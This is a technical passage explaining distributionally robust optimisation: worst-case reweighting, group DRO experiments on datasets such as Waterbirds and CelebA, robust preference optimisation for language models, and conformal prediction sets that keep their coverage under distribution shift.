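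To see why, suppose all the pictures are of a single kind and 70 per cent of them show a pedestrian. Under log loss, ordinary training predicts 0.7. With the modified chi-squared set and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can lower the true share to 0.555, and the robust prediction is the same. As ρ grows, the prediction falls to 0.5 and stays there. If it fell below 0.5, pictures with a pedestrian would have the higher loss, and the adversary would raise their share instead.

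The predicted class therefore stays the same, but the confidence changes. In the example, the worst-case log loss is 0.73 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.69 for a prediction of 0.555. Robust training could still be useful for a system that hands doubtful cases to a person, because the theorem shows only that it does not change which class the system picks.

The last theorem doesn't assume unlimited data or an unlimited model, and it covers any differentiable loss and any model that outputs a single number. Hu and colleagues show that ordinary training with a steeper loss could converge to any solution that robust training converges to. A steeper loss penalises bad mistakes more heavily relative to mild ones, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. Under a mild condition, which always holds for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the steeper loss is itself a standard kind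 of classification loss, so minimising it with unlimited data and an unlimited model gives the best classifier for the source.

This is weaker than saying that the two methods choose the same classifier. When the model is too simple to represent the best classifier, different losses can select different classifiers, and a steeper loss gives outliers more influence. The robust classifier may then differ from the ordinary one, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to make fewer mistakes after a shift.

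In regression, the robust choice can differ from the ordinary one, because developers usually care about the same loss in use as in training, and squared errors can take any size. Suppose one model has a squared error of 1 on every example, and another has a squared error of 0 on nine-tenths of the examples and 9 on the rest. Ordinary training selects the second, which has the lower average, 0.9 against 1. With ρ = 0.1, the second model's worst case is 1.75 while the first's is still 1, so robust training selects the first. Hu and colleagues warn that the steeper loss also makes regression extremely sensitive to outliers, so the data need careful cleaning first.

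### Tying the adversary's hands

Hu and colleagues trace the problem partly to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. Their remedy is to sort the training examples into categories and let the adversary change only how common each category is. Everything within a category keeps its relative probability. With the modified chi-squared distance and a small radius,

worst-case error = e + √(ρ × variance of the error rate between categories).

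The second term now measures something the average error does not. If the categories are day and rainy night, the adversary with ρ = 0.1 can raise the share of rainy nights from 10 to 19.5 per cent. Detector A's worst-case error is then 9.7 per cent, while B's stays at 8, so B now does better on the criterion.

The developers have to supply the categories. Hu and colleagues suggest using classes, sub-categories such as types of flu, or the time and place of collection. They reason that data collected in the same circumstances are likely to become more or less common together. For models that are linear in their parameters, they prove that the excess worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4).

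The experiments compared ERM with both kinds of adversary on eight datasets, using linear models, Kullback-Leibler sets with a radius of 0.5, and 50 random splits. The table gives error rates in per cent for five of the datasets, with the classes themselves as the categories. The worst case is taken over changes in the class proportions.

| Dataset | Source: ERM | Source: free adversary | Source: by category | Worst case: ERM | Worst case: free adversary | Worst case: by category |
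|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Hu and colleagues ran four more comparisons with sub-categories, bringing the total to twelve. In all twelve, training against the free adversary led to a higher source error than ERM. The theorem on error rates implies that its worst-case error against that adversary was also no lower than ERM's. It did achieve the lowest worst-case value of the smooth loss it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suspect that outliers caused the extra mistakes.

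Training against changes in the categories gave the lowest worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons and nearly tied with ERM in the twelfth. It usually lowered accuracy on the source data, and on one version of the Letter data the source error rose from 17.5 to 34.2 per cent. These tests favoured the method, because Hu and colleagues used the same categories and radius to train the classifier and to score it. The tests do not show how the method performs when the real shift does not follow the categories.

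Later work on labelled groups used this setting. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) gives a similar reason for avoiding general divergence sets, which is that they can produce "overly pessimistic models". *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) still cites Hu and colleagues as a source of the approach.

### Subpopulations that nobody has labelled

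Sometimes developers cannot sort their data into the groups that matter. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants their race. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) therefore presents a method that protects every subpopulation above a minimum size, whether or not anyone has identified it.

Their adversary selects by input alone. It may choose any distribution of inputs that makes up at least a share α₀ of the source, but it may not touch p(y|x). This is covariate shift with an unknown target whose importance weights never exceed 1/α₀. With L(x) as the expected loss at input x, training minimises

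worst-case loss = the minimum over η of {η + (1/α₀) × average of max(L(x) − η, 0)}.

The best η is the level of expected loss that separates the worst fraction α₀ of inputs from the rest, and the whole expression equals the average loss over that fraction.

The restriction to inputs matters most when labels are noisy. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random, and a perfect detector disagrees with exactly those labels. An adversary that can pick any tenth of the examples will pick the mislabelled ones, making the detector's measured error 100 per cent, but one that has to pick pictures by their content cannot find a tenth with an expected error above 10 per cent. The restriction also gives the sensible answer for the two detectors in the rain. With α₀ = 0.1, A's worst case is 50 per cent and B's is 8 per cent, and calculating these doesn't require labelling the rainy nights.

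Estimating L(x) is difficult because most datasets have only one outcome for each input. If several people label each example, developers can average over the labels. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input. Their training objective spreads each example's loss over its neighbours, with a penalty that grows with distance, and counts only what remains above η. This mostly removes the excess loss of a single mislabelled picture, but a cluster of hard pictures keeps its high loss. A smoothness constant controls the spreading. The method is ERM when the constant is zero, and it approaches training against an adversary that picks individual examples as the constant grows.

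Duchi and colleagues prove that the trained model's loss on the worst subpopulation comes close to the lowest attainable value of a somewhat more cautious objective. In the version they mostly use, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples and d inputs, so with ten inputs, halving it could take about 2,000 times as much data. A faster rate of n^(−1/4) holds for a weaker guarantee, that the training objective is not much lower than the worst-case loss.

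Their simulations went better than this rate suggests. In 15 per cent of the data, the trend ran opposite to the trend in the noisy majority. A line fitted by ERM had an average error of 1 on the minority and 0.8 on the majority. An adversary that picked individual examples mostly chose noisy ones from the majority, while the adversary restricted to inputs picked out the minority. Training against the restricted adversary had a substantial advantage over both alternatives with 500 examples and up to ten inputs, and a consistent advantage with 50 inputs and more than 1,000 examples. Duchi and colleagues set α₀ to 0.3, twice the true share of the minority, but the loss was at most 1.2 times that of the ideal model for every size of subpopulation they tested.

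In a test on real data, models predicted how similar people would judge two words to be. Each pair had 13 human ratings, so Duchi and colleagues could estimate the expected loss directly. On the worst 5 per cent or so of pairs, ERM's predictions were close to random. Training against individual examples cut the error there by almost half, and training against subpopulations cut it further. The subpopulation method also did best when trained on red wines and tested on white ones. The theory does not explain that success, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines.

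The results for classification were less impressive. Duchi and colleagues used criminal records to predict whether people would reoffend. They split the test data by each of seven yes-or-no attributes and recorded the error rate for the worse-off group in each split. Training against individual examples raised this error on every split, by 1 to 11 percentage points. Training against subpopulations, with the better of two smoothness settings, lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits. On the seventh, between younger and older people, ERM had its highest error, 44.6 per cent, and training against subpopulations brought no improvement. They set α₀ to 0.4, so the guarantee did not cover groups that made up less than 40 per cent of the source.

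The guarantee also excludes inputs missing from the source, since no subpopulation of the source contains them. The worst fraction α₀ of inputs may also be a collection that no real shift would produce. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) assumes that real shifts affect groups with a simple description and restricts the adversary to those groups. It reports less pessimism as a result, and robustness to noise in the training data.

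### Hard populations and noisy ones

Averaging over outcomes removes the noise in single labels but not noise that affects a whole region of inputs. If fog hides pedestrians completely, every detector has a high expected loss on foggy pictures. An adversary that favours high loss will put more weight on these pictures, where no detector can reduce the loss, and less on pictures where a better detector could.

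Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, address this by having the adversary maximise regret. The newsvendor's regret compared an order with the best order for the same demand. Here it compares a model f with the best model in its family for the same population P:

regret of f on P = loss of f on P − lowest loss on P of any model in the family.

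Their example has two populations. In one, every value is 0.1, and in the other, values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is a single number used to estimate both means, the loss is squared error, and only two estimates are available.

| Estimate | Loss, constant population | Loss, noisy population | Regret, constant population | Regret, noisy population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
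| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. Of that 0.26, 0.25 is noise that no estimate can remove. The choice lowers the loss on the noisy population by 0.03 but raises it on the constant one by 0.21. Minimising the worst-case regret leads to 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case, with three models and two populations, where DRO makes the better choice. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two populations, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. DRO chooses the third model, which is almost as good as the second on the first population and far better on the other. Minimax regret chooses the second, because it compares each model's loss with the lowest loss on the same population. The first model's loss of 0 therefore gives the third model a regret of slightly more than 0.5, while the second model's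 regret is 0.5 on both populations. Agarwal and Zhang note that such a low loss could arise in practice from overfitting to one population's data.

For their main guarantee, they assume losses between 0 and 1 and a finite list of possible targets, each with importance weights of at most B. With high probability, the trained model's regret on every target in the list is at most

the lowest worst-case regret of any model in the family + a term of order B/√n.

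If one model is nearly the best for every target, the trained model does nearly as well as that model on each target. The corresponding guarantee for DRO only keeps the loss on every target below roughly the lowest attainable worst-case loss. When the targets have the same mean but different amounts of noise, that limit is the variance of the noisiest target, whereas the regret guarantee gives each target a limit based on its own variance. For squared loss and a convex family of models, the extra term in the regret guarantee shrinks faster, as B/n, while the worst-case loss of DRO can still converge no faster than about 1/√n.

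Like importance weighting, these bounds have trouble with large weights. They require a finite upper limit B on the weights, and none exists for the shifted normal target in the earlier example. A more exact version of the first bound replaces B/√n with a term that depends mainly on the mean squared weight. Agarwal and Zhang also propose dividing each target's regret by a measure of the size of its weights, so that distant targets do not loosen the guarantee for those near the source.

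The algorithm first fits the best model for each target in the list. It then repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of the targets and increases the weight of those on which the model's regret is high. The final answer is an average over all the rounds. The method suits policy evaluation because each new policy a website considers implies its own weights, and the method can fit one reward model that has low regret for all of them.

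Agarwal and Zhang rely on theorems and small constructed examples, so experiments are still needed to show how often regret beats loss on real data. Two later papers try to reduce the computation that minimising worst-case regret requires, under the name "minimax excess risk optimization". *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) avoids fitting the best models in advance by training a separate model for each population alongside the main one. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) develops faster methods for a fixed training sample, where the lowest attainable loss for each group is also usually unknown. Each population therefore needs its own model as the standard, and that standard is least reliable for small populations, whose few examples are the easiest to overfit.

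## Training for the worst-performing group, from bird photographs to language models

Developers often suspect in advance which situations will cause trouble. *Group DRO* lets them define those situations as groups, such as day and rainy night, and trains the model to perform as well as possible on the group it handles worst. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the named groups. The method of Hu and colleagues also let the adversary change how common each category was, but limited the change with a φ-divergence. Group DRO has no such limit, so rainy nights can make up any share of driving from none to all.

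Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, and let q_g be the share that the adversary gives to that group. Training solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ),

where the shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. The sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. If a model errs on at most 10 per cent of each group, it errs on at most 10 per cent of any mixture of them, and nobody needs to know the mixture. In return, developers have to record the group of every training example, though the model does not need this label in use.

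### Updating the weights and the model in turn

Later work usually starts from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two updates. It first multiplies each weight by exp(η_q × the group's current loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then moves θ a small distance η_θ in the direction that reduces the weighted loss fastest.

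Suppose the model is a single number θ, used as the prediction for everyone. The true value is 0 in a group with nine-tenths of the data and 1 in the other group, and the loss is the squared error. ERM chooses θ = 0.1, with a loss of 0.01 on the large group and 0.81 on the small one. If training starts there with both weights at 0.5, η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1, the first update changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69. The gradient of the weighted loss is then 0.31 × 0.2 − 0.69 × 1.8 = −1.18, so θ rises to 0.218 and the small group's loss falls to 0.61. Further steps move θ towards 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. The average loss over the data rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

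In practice, the algorithm draws examples from a randomly chosen group, changes only that group's weight, and then rescales all the weights. An earlier algorithm concentrated at each step on the group with the worst average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. They prove that, for convex losses, the gap between its worst-group loss and the best attainable one shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

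In the example, fixed weights of one half on each group would have given the same answer as the adversary's weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss is convex, although finding them requires solving the group DRO problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. In one small constructed case, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a loss of 1.

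### Birds, hair colour and contradictions

Sagawa and colleagues wanted to stop models from relying on *spurious correlations*, patterns that help with most training examples but have nothing to do with the right answer. They tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a known spurious correlation.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of the landbirds against land. Each combination of bird and background is a group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 pictures.

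CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 show blond men. The model classifies the hair as blond or dark. In MultiNLI, the model is given two sentences and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence usually accompany a contradiction. The smallest group consists of pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first, and it has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

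### Why large networks gained little at first

Sagawa and colleagues first trained the networks in the standard way, until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. The researchers then tried a much stronger penalty on large parameter values and, separately, stopping the training early. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
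|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
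| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has a loss close to zero on every group, so the adversary has no high-loss group to choose. The errors appear only on new examples, because a network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement at this stage, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent.

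The penalty and early stopping are both forms of *regularisation*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A regularised network cannot get every training example right, and ERM and group DRO differ in which examples they get wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM got only 35.7 per cent of its worst group right even in the training data, while group DRO got 97.5 per cent right. Regularisation had also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO kept most of that advantage on new pictures.

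Small groups still lose more accuracy on new data than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the adversary gives more weight to the small group even when the training losses are equal. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one percentage point.

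The table makes group DRO's advantage over ERM look too large, because strong regularisation lowers ERM's accuracy on its worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7 per cent on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, against 63.7, 47.8 and 66.4 for ERM. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group gave 88.0, 83.3 and 64.8, so it achieved most of group DRO's gain on the two sets of photographs without an adversary.

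### Balancing the data or retraining one layer

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) argued this point further. Their simplest method discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this keeps 224 of the 4,795 pictures. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the model has to recognise toxic online comments. The groups in this dataset depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion or a gender.

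Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network by ERM and then replaced only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. They fitted the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent from both studies.

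| Study and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues: ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Idrissi and colleagues: groups cut to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Idrissi and colleagues: group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues: ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues: new last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
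| Kirichenko and colleagues: group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the four datasets, cutting the groups to equal size scored 78.8 per cent and group DRO scored 80.5. Cutting the groups also shortened one pass through the data from 39 minutes to 5. The difference between group DRO and the balancing methods was statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious pattern there is too mild to justify discarding most of the data, and that group DRO can correct for it more gently. By their counts, about 7 per cent of the MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word.

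Sagawa and colleagues reported 47.8 per cent accuracy for ERM on the worst CelebA group, while Idrissi and colleagues reported 79.7 per cent. Choosing the settings and the stopping point more carefully evidently recovers much of the gain that group DRO seemed to give on these photographs.

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues helps to explain why retraining one layer can be enough. They trained networks on Waterbirds by ERM, then tested them on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. But when Kirichenko and colleagues paired each picture of a car or a truck with a handwritten digit that always revealed the label, they could not recover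 the vehicle well from the network's features. Retraining also worked much better with held-out examples than with the original training data. The Waterbirds held-out set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so it has a far larger share of the rare combinations than the data used to train group DRO.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data, a harder test than photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. They found that the method could raise worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

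### Groups that nobody has labelled

All of these methods require group labels at some point. Just Train Twice is one attempt to avoid this. It trains a network briefly, assumes that the examples it gets wrong are those where the spurious pattern fails, and trains a second network with those examples repeated many times. In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1 per cent, against 73.5 for ERM. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each *class*, which also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2.

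These figures still rely on group labels in the validation set, the held-out data on which developers choose a model's settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO fell from 80.5 to 65.6 per cent, below the 73.5 per cent that plain ERM achieved when group labels guided the choice. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Duchi and colleagues' method for protecting unlabelled subpopulations needs no group labels in its training objective, but developers still have to choose its settings.

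Training for the worst-performing group can still work when the groups are only roughly correct. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent when training used the correct groups and 37.8 per cent for ERM.

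### Choosing what a language model trains on

Large language models learn from a mixture of sources, or domains, such as encyclopedias, web pages and computer code, and developers have to decide how much of each to include. DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, treats the domains as groups. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it runs group DRO on a small stand-in model and then fixes the resulting domain weights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Group DRO thus sets the proportions of the dataset, and the large model can train in the ordinary way.

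Researchers have also applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into groups by difficulty, because common or easy prompts can otherwise dominate the average.

Raw loss is a poor guide in both cases, because some text is hard to predict however good the model is, and the hardest bin of problems may contain many that the model cannot yet solve. Agarwal and Zhang's regret criterion would account for this if developers could estimate the lowest attainable loss for each group.

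Corrupted examples cause similar trouble because they often have the highest losses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* describes a 2021 method, DORO, that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples during training. This risks discarding examples from the minority that the training was supposed to protect. The 2026 paper itself modifies DRO to cope with noisy losses in distillation, in which a student model learns from several teachers.

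### Learning from people's preferences

After pretraining, developers use human judgements to shape a model's answers. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a rater reads a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred answer y⁺ more likely and the rejected answer y⁻ less likely than a reference model would. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

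where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and the reference model, σ converts any number into a probability, and β is a constant. If the two models agree, the loss is 0.69. If the trained model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β = 1 is 0.22.

An adversary could change who judges the answers, what people ask, or which answer they prefer. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) deals with changes in who judges. It computes a DPO loss on each of several preference datasets, for example from raters in different countries, and minimises the worst weighted sum of these losses. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that this method does not address distribution shift and has no theoretical guarantees or tests under shifted preferences. The first objection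 goes too far, because a worst-case weighting protects against changes in the groups' shares. The same paper describes another 2024 approach, which needs no group labels. It infers subpopulations of raters from their choices, fits a separate reward model to each, and trains the language model against the worst case among them.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the adversary change the prompts. The target may be any distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the source, so with ρ = 0.1 the adversary can move a tenth of the probability. If it has to stay within the training data, its best move is to take that tenth from the pairs with the lowest loss and put it all on the pair with the highest. One mislabelled pair could then carry a tenth of the weight. The paper proves that its robust DPO algorithm converges when the model's log-probabilities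 are essentially linear in fixed features, which is far simpler than a real language model.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead keeps the prompts and answers fixed and treats the preferences as uncertain. The paper argues that developers control the source of prompts and answers, but that human preference is inherently noisy and more data are unlikely to settle it. The method starts from an estimate of how often people would prefer one answer to the other. If the estimate is 70 per cent and the adversary may move it by ten points either way, the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss is 60 per cent, so the model still favours the same answer but less strongly. This adversary resembles the one in Chen and colleagues' regression, which chooses outcomes for given inputs. The method does not protect against users asking about subjects that the raters never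 saw.

### Several labelled sources and an unlabelled target

Group DRO ignores anything developers know about the target. Often they have plenty of target inputs and lack only the outcomes. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use those inputs. Their uncertainty set keeps the target's own p(x) and mixes only the relations between input and outcome:

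p(y|x) = Σ γ_l p_l(y|x),

where p_l(y|x) is the relation in source l, and the adversary chooses the shares γ_l.

Suppose two hospitals have records of a complication, and a third knows only the ages of its patients.

| Hospital | Older patients | Risk for younger patients | Risk for older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| New | 80% | unknown | unknown |

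Any mixture of A and B has between 20 and 40 per cent older patients and an overall risk between 14 and 36 per cent, so group DRO does not cover the new hospital's age mix. The conditional version fixes the share of older patients at the new hospital's 80 per cent, which puts the overall risk between 26 and 52 per cent. If all the hospitals had the same age distribution, the two methods would be equivalent.

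To train the model, Guo, Wang and colleagues need to know how inputs and outcomes would be jointly distributed if source l's relation between them held for the target's inputs. They fit a classifier on source l, apply it to the target inputs, and add the same kind of weighted correction as in doubly robust policy evaluation. Errors in the classifier and the weights affect the estimate mainly through their product, so each can be fairly inaccurate as long as both improve with more data. The correction requires every source to cover the full range of the target's inputs. The fitted parameters approach those of the ideal worst-case model at a rate of √(d/n), where d is the number of input variables and n is the number of examples in the smallest source.

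Error bars for those parameters are harder to obtain. When two sources are nearly alike, the share the adversary assigns to one of them can swing between 0 and 1 from one sample to the next. When they differ sharply in a few respects, the share can stick at 0. In both cases the estimates do not follow a normal distribution, and in simulations the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true value too rarely. Guo, Wang and colleagues perturb the estimated quantities several hundred times, compute an interval for each version after dropping extreme ones, and take the union of the intervals. The resulting intervals kept the intended coverage.

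In a simulation with two sources, the conditional method had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ERM at every proportion of the sources from 10 to 90 per cent. The test favoured this method because Guo, Wang and colleagues measured the worst case over the same set that the method trains against.

The new hospital can still fall outside the set, because the shares γ_l are the same for every patient. For example, the set excludes a hospital that resembles A for younger patients, with a risk of 10 per cent, and B for older ones, with a risk of 60 per cent.

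### Outside the mixtures

Several newer methods let the data within each group change. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* treats the distribution within each group as uncertain. *TPO* (2026) applies this idea to preference data, using an adversary that works at three levels. It picks the worst preferences for each prompt, then the worst distribution of prompts within each group, then the worst mix of groups. This covers shifts that group DRO misses, but each additional kind of shift the adversary can make may also make the model more cautious. Developers also have to decide how large a shift to allow at each level.

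Plain group DRO guarantees performance only on mixtures of the groups that developers supplied, and only as far as the training examples represent those groups. In Waterbirds, every land background is a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. A photograph of a gull in a car park falls outside any mixture of the four groups, so a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent does not guarantee that the model will recognise the bird.

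## Prediction sets that keep their coverage after a shift

A classifier that cannot identify the gull in the car park could still list a few species that the bird might be. Such a list is a *prediction set*. For a regression model, it is usually an interval. The set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true outcome. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for making the sets just large enough to reach a chosen coverage, such as 90 per cent. It works with any model, and in its basic form it does not change the model's predictions.

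### A threshold from held-out data

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a fitted model and held-out examples, which have known outcomes and were not used to fit the model. Each held-out example gets a score that is high when the model predicts its outcome badly. The score can be the size of the error in regression or the log loss in classification. With n held-out examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold.

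Suppose a model forecasts temperatures and there are 99 held-out forecasts. For 90 per cent coverage, k is 90, so if the 90th smallest error is 3 degrees, every new forecast becomes an interval of plus or minus 3 degrees. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals, but the same coverage.

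After a shift, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose a detector's sets contain the truth for 95 per cent of daytime pictures and 45 per cent of rainy-night ones. Coverage is 90 per cent if rainy nights make up a tenth of the pictures, but it falls to 70 per cent if they make up half, and the sets themselves show no sign of the drop.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 records of aerofoil noise. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, held out another quarter and tested on the rest. Over 5,000 random splits, intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered 90.2 per cent on ordinary test data, but only 82.2 per cent on test data drawn with a bias in two of the five inputs.

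### Reweighting the held-out scores

Tibshirani and colleagues fix this by weighting each held-out score by its importance weight w(x). They also add an artificial infinite score, which carries the weight of the new input. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 per cent of the total. Coverage is then at least 90 per cent for any sample size, provided that p(y|x) has not changed, the weights are correct up to a constant factor, and the source can produce every input that the target can.

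The infinite score matters when the new input is very unusual. If its weight is more than a tenth of the total, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. In the earlier example of a normal target shifted by three standard deviations, if the weights of 10,000 held-out points add up to about 10,000, their expected total, roughly a fifth of the target gets an infinite interval. The guarantee still holds, but the intervals for those inputs give no information about the outcome.

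On the aerofoil data, the true weights brought average coverage back to 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more from split to split, about as much as it does for ordinary conformal prediction when the held-out sample is cut to the effective sample size. Weights estimated by logistic regression and by random forests, a more flexible classifier, both gave average coverage of 91.0 per cent. Logistic regression had exactly the right form for this artificial shift. The random forests led to some much longer intervals, and in about 2 per cent of cases they estimated the probability that an input came from the target as exactly 1. This would have made the input's weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped it.

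With many more inputs than five, the weights may be practically impossible to estimate unless the shift has a simple cause. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of two hospitals whose patients differ only in how common some characteristic is, such as being female. If women make up 30 per cent of patients at the source hospital and 60 per cent at the target hospital, each woman has a weight of 2 and each man a weight of 4/7, however many other measurements the records contain.

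### Coverage for every distribution within a radius

The other repair uses no weights. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) require 90 per cent coverage for every distribution within a φ-divergence of ρ from the source, the same kind of set of distributions that Ben-Tal and colleagues used for the shop. They centre this set on the source distribution of the scores. A shift never changes the scores' distribution by more than it changes the data's, so the guarantee also covers every data distribution within ρ of the source, whether the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them changed.

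Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the source. Misses can be treated like a classifier's errors, so with the modified chi-squared distance the earlier formula for the worst-case error gives

worst-case coverage = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

Setting this to 0.9 with ρ = 0.1 and squaring gives

1.1β² − 1.9β + 0.81 = 0,

and the root above 0.9 is β = 0.961. The developers therefore use the threshold that covers 96.1 per cent of the source. It misses 3.9 per cent of cases there, and the worst permitted shift raises that to 10.

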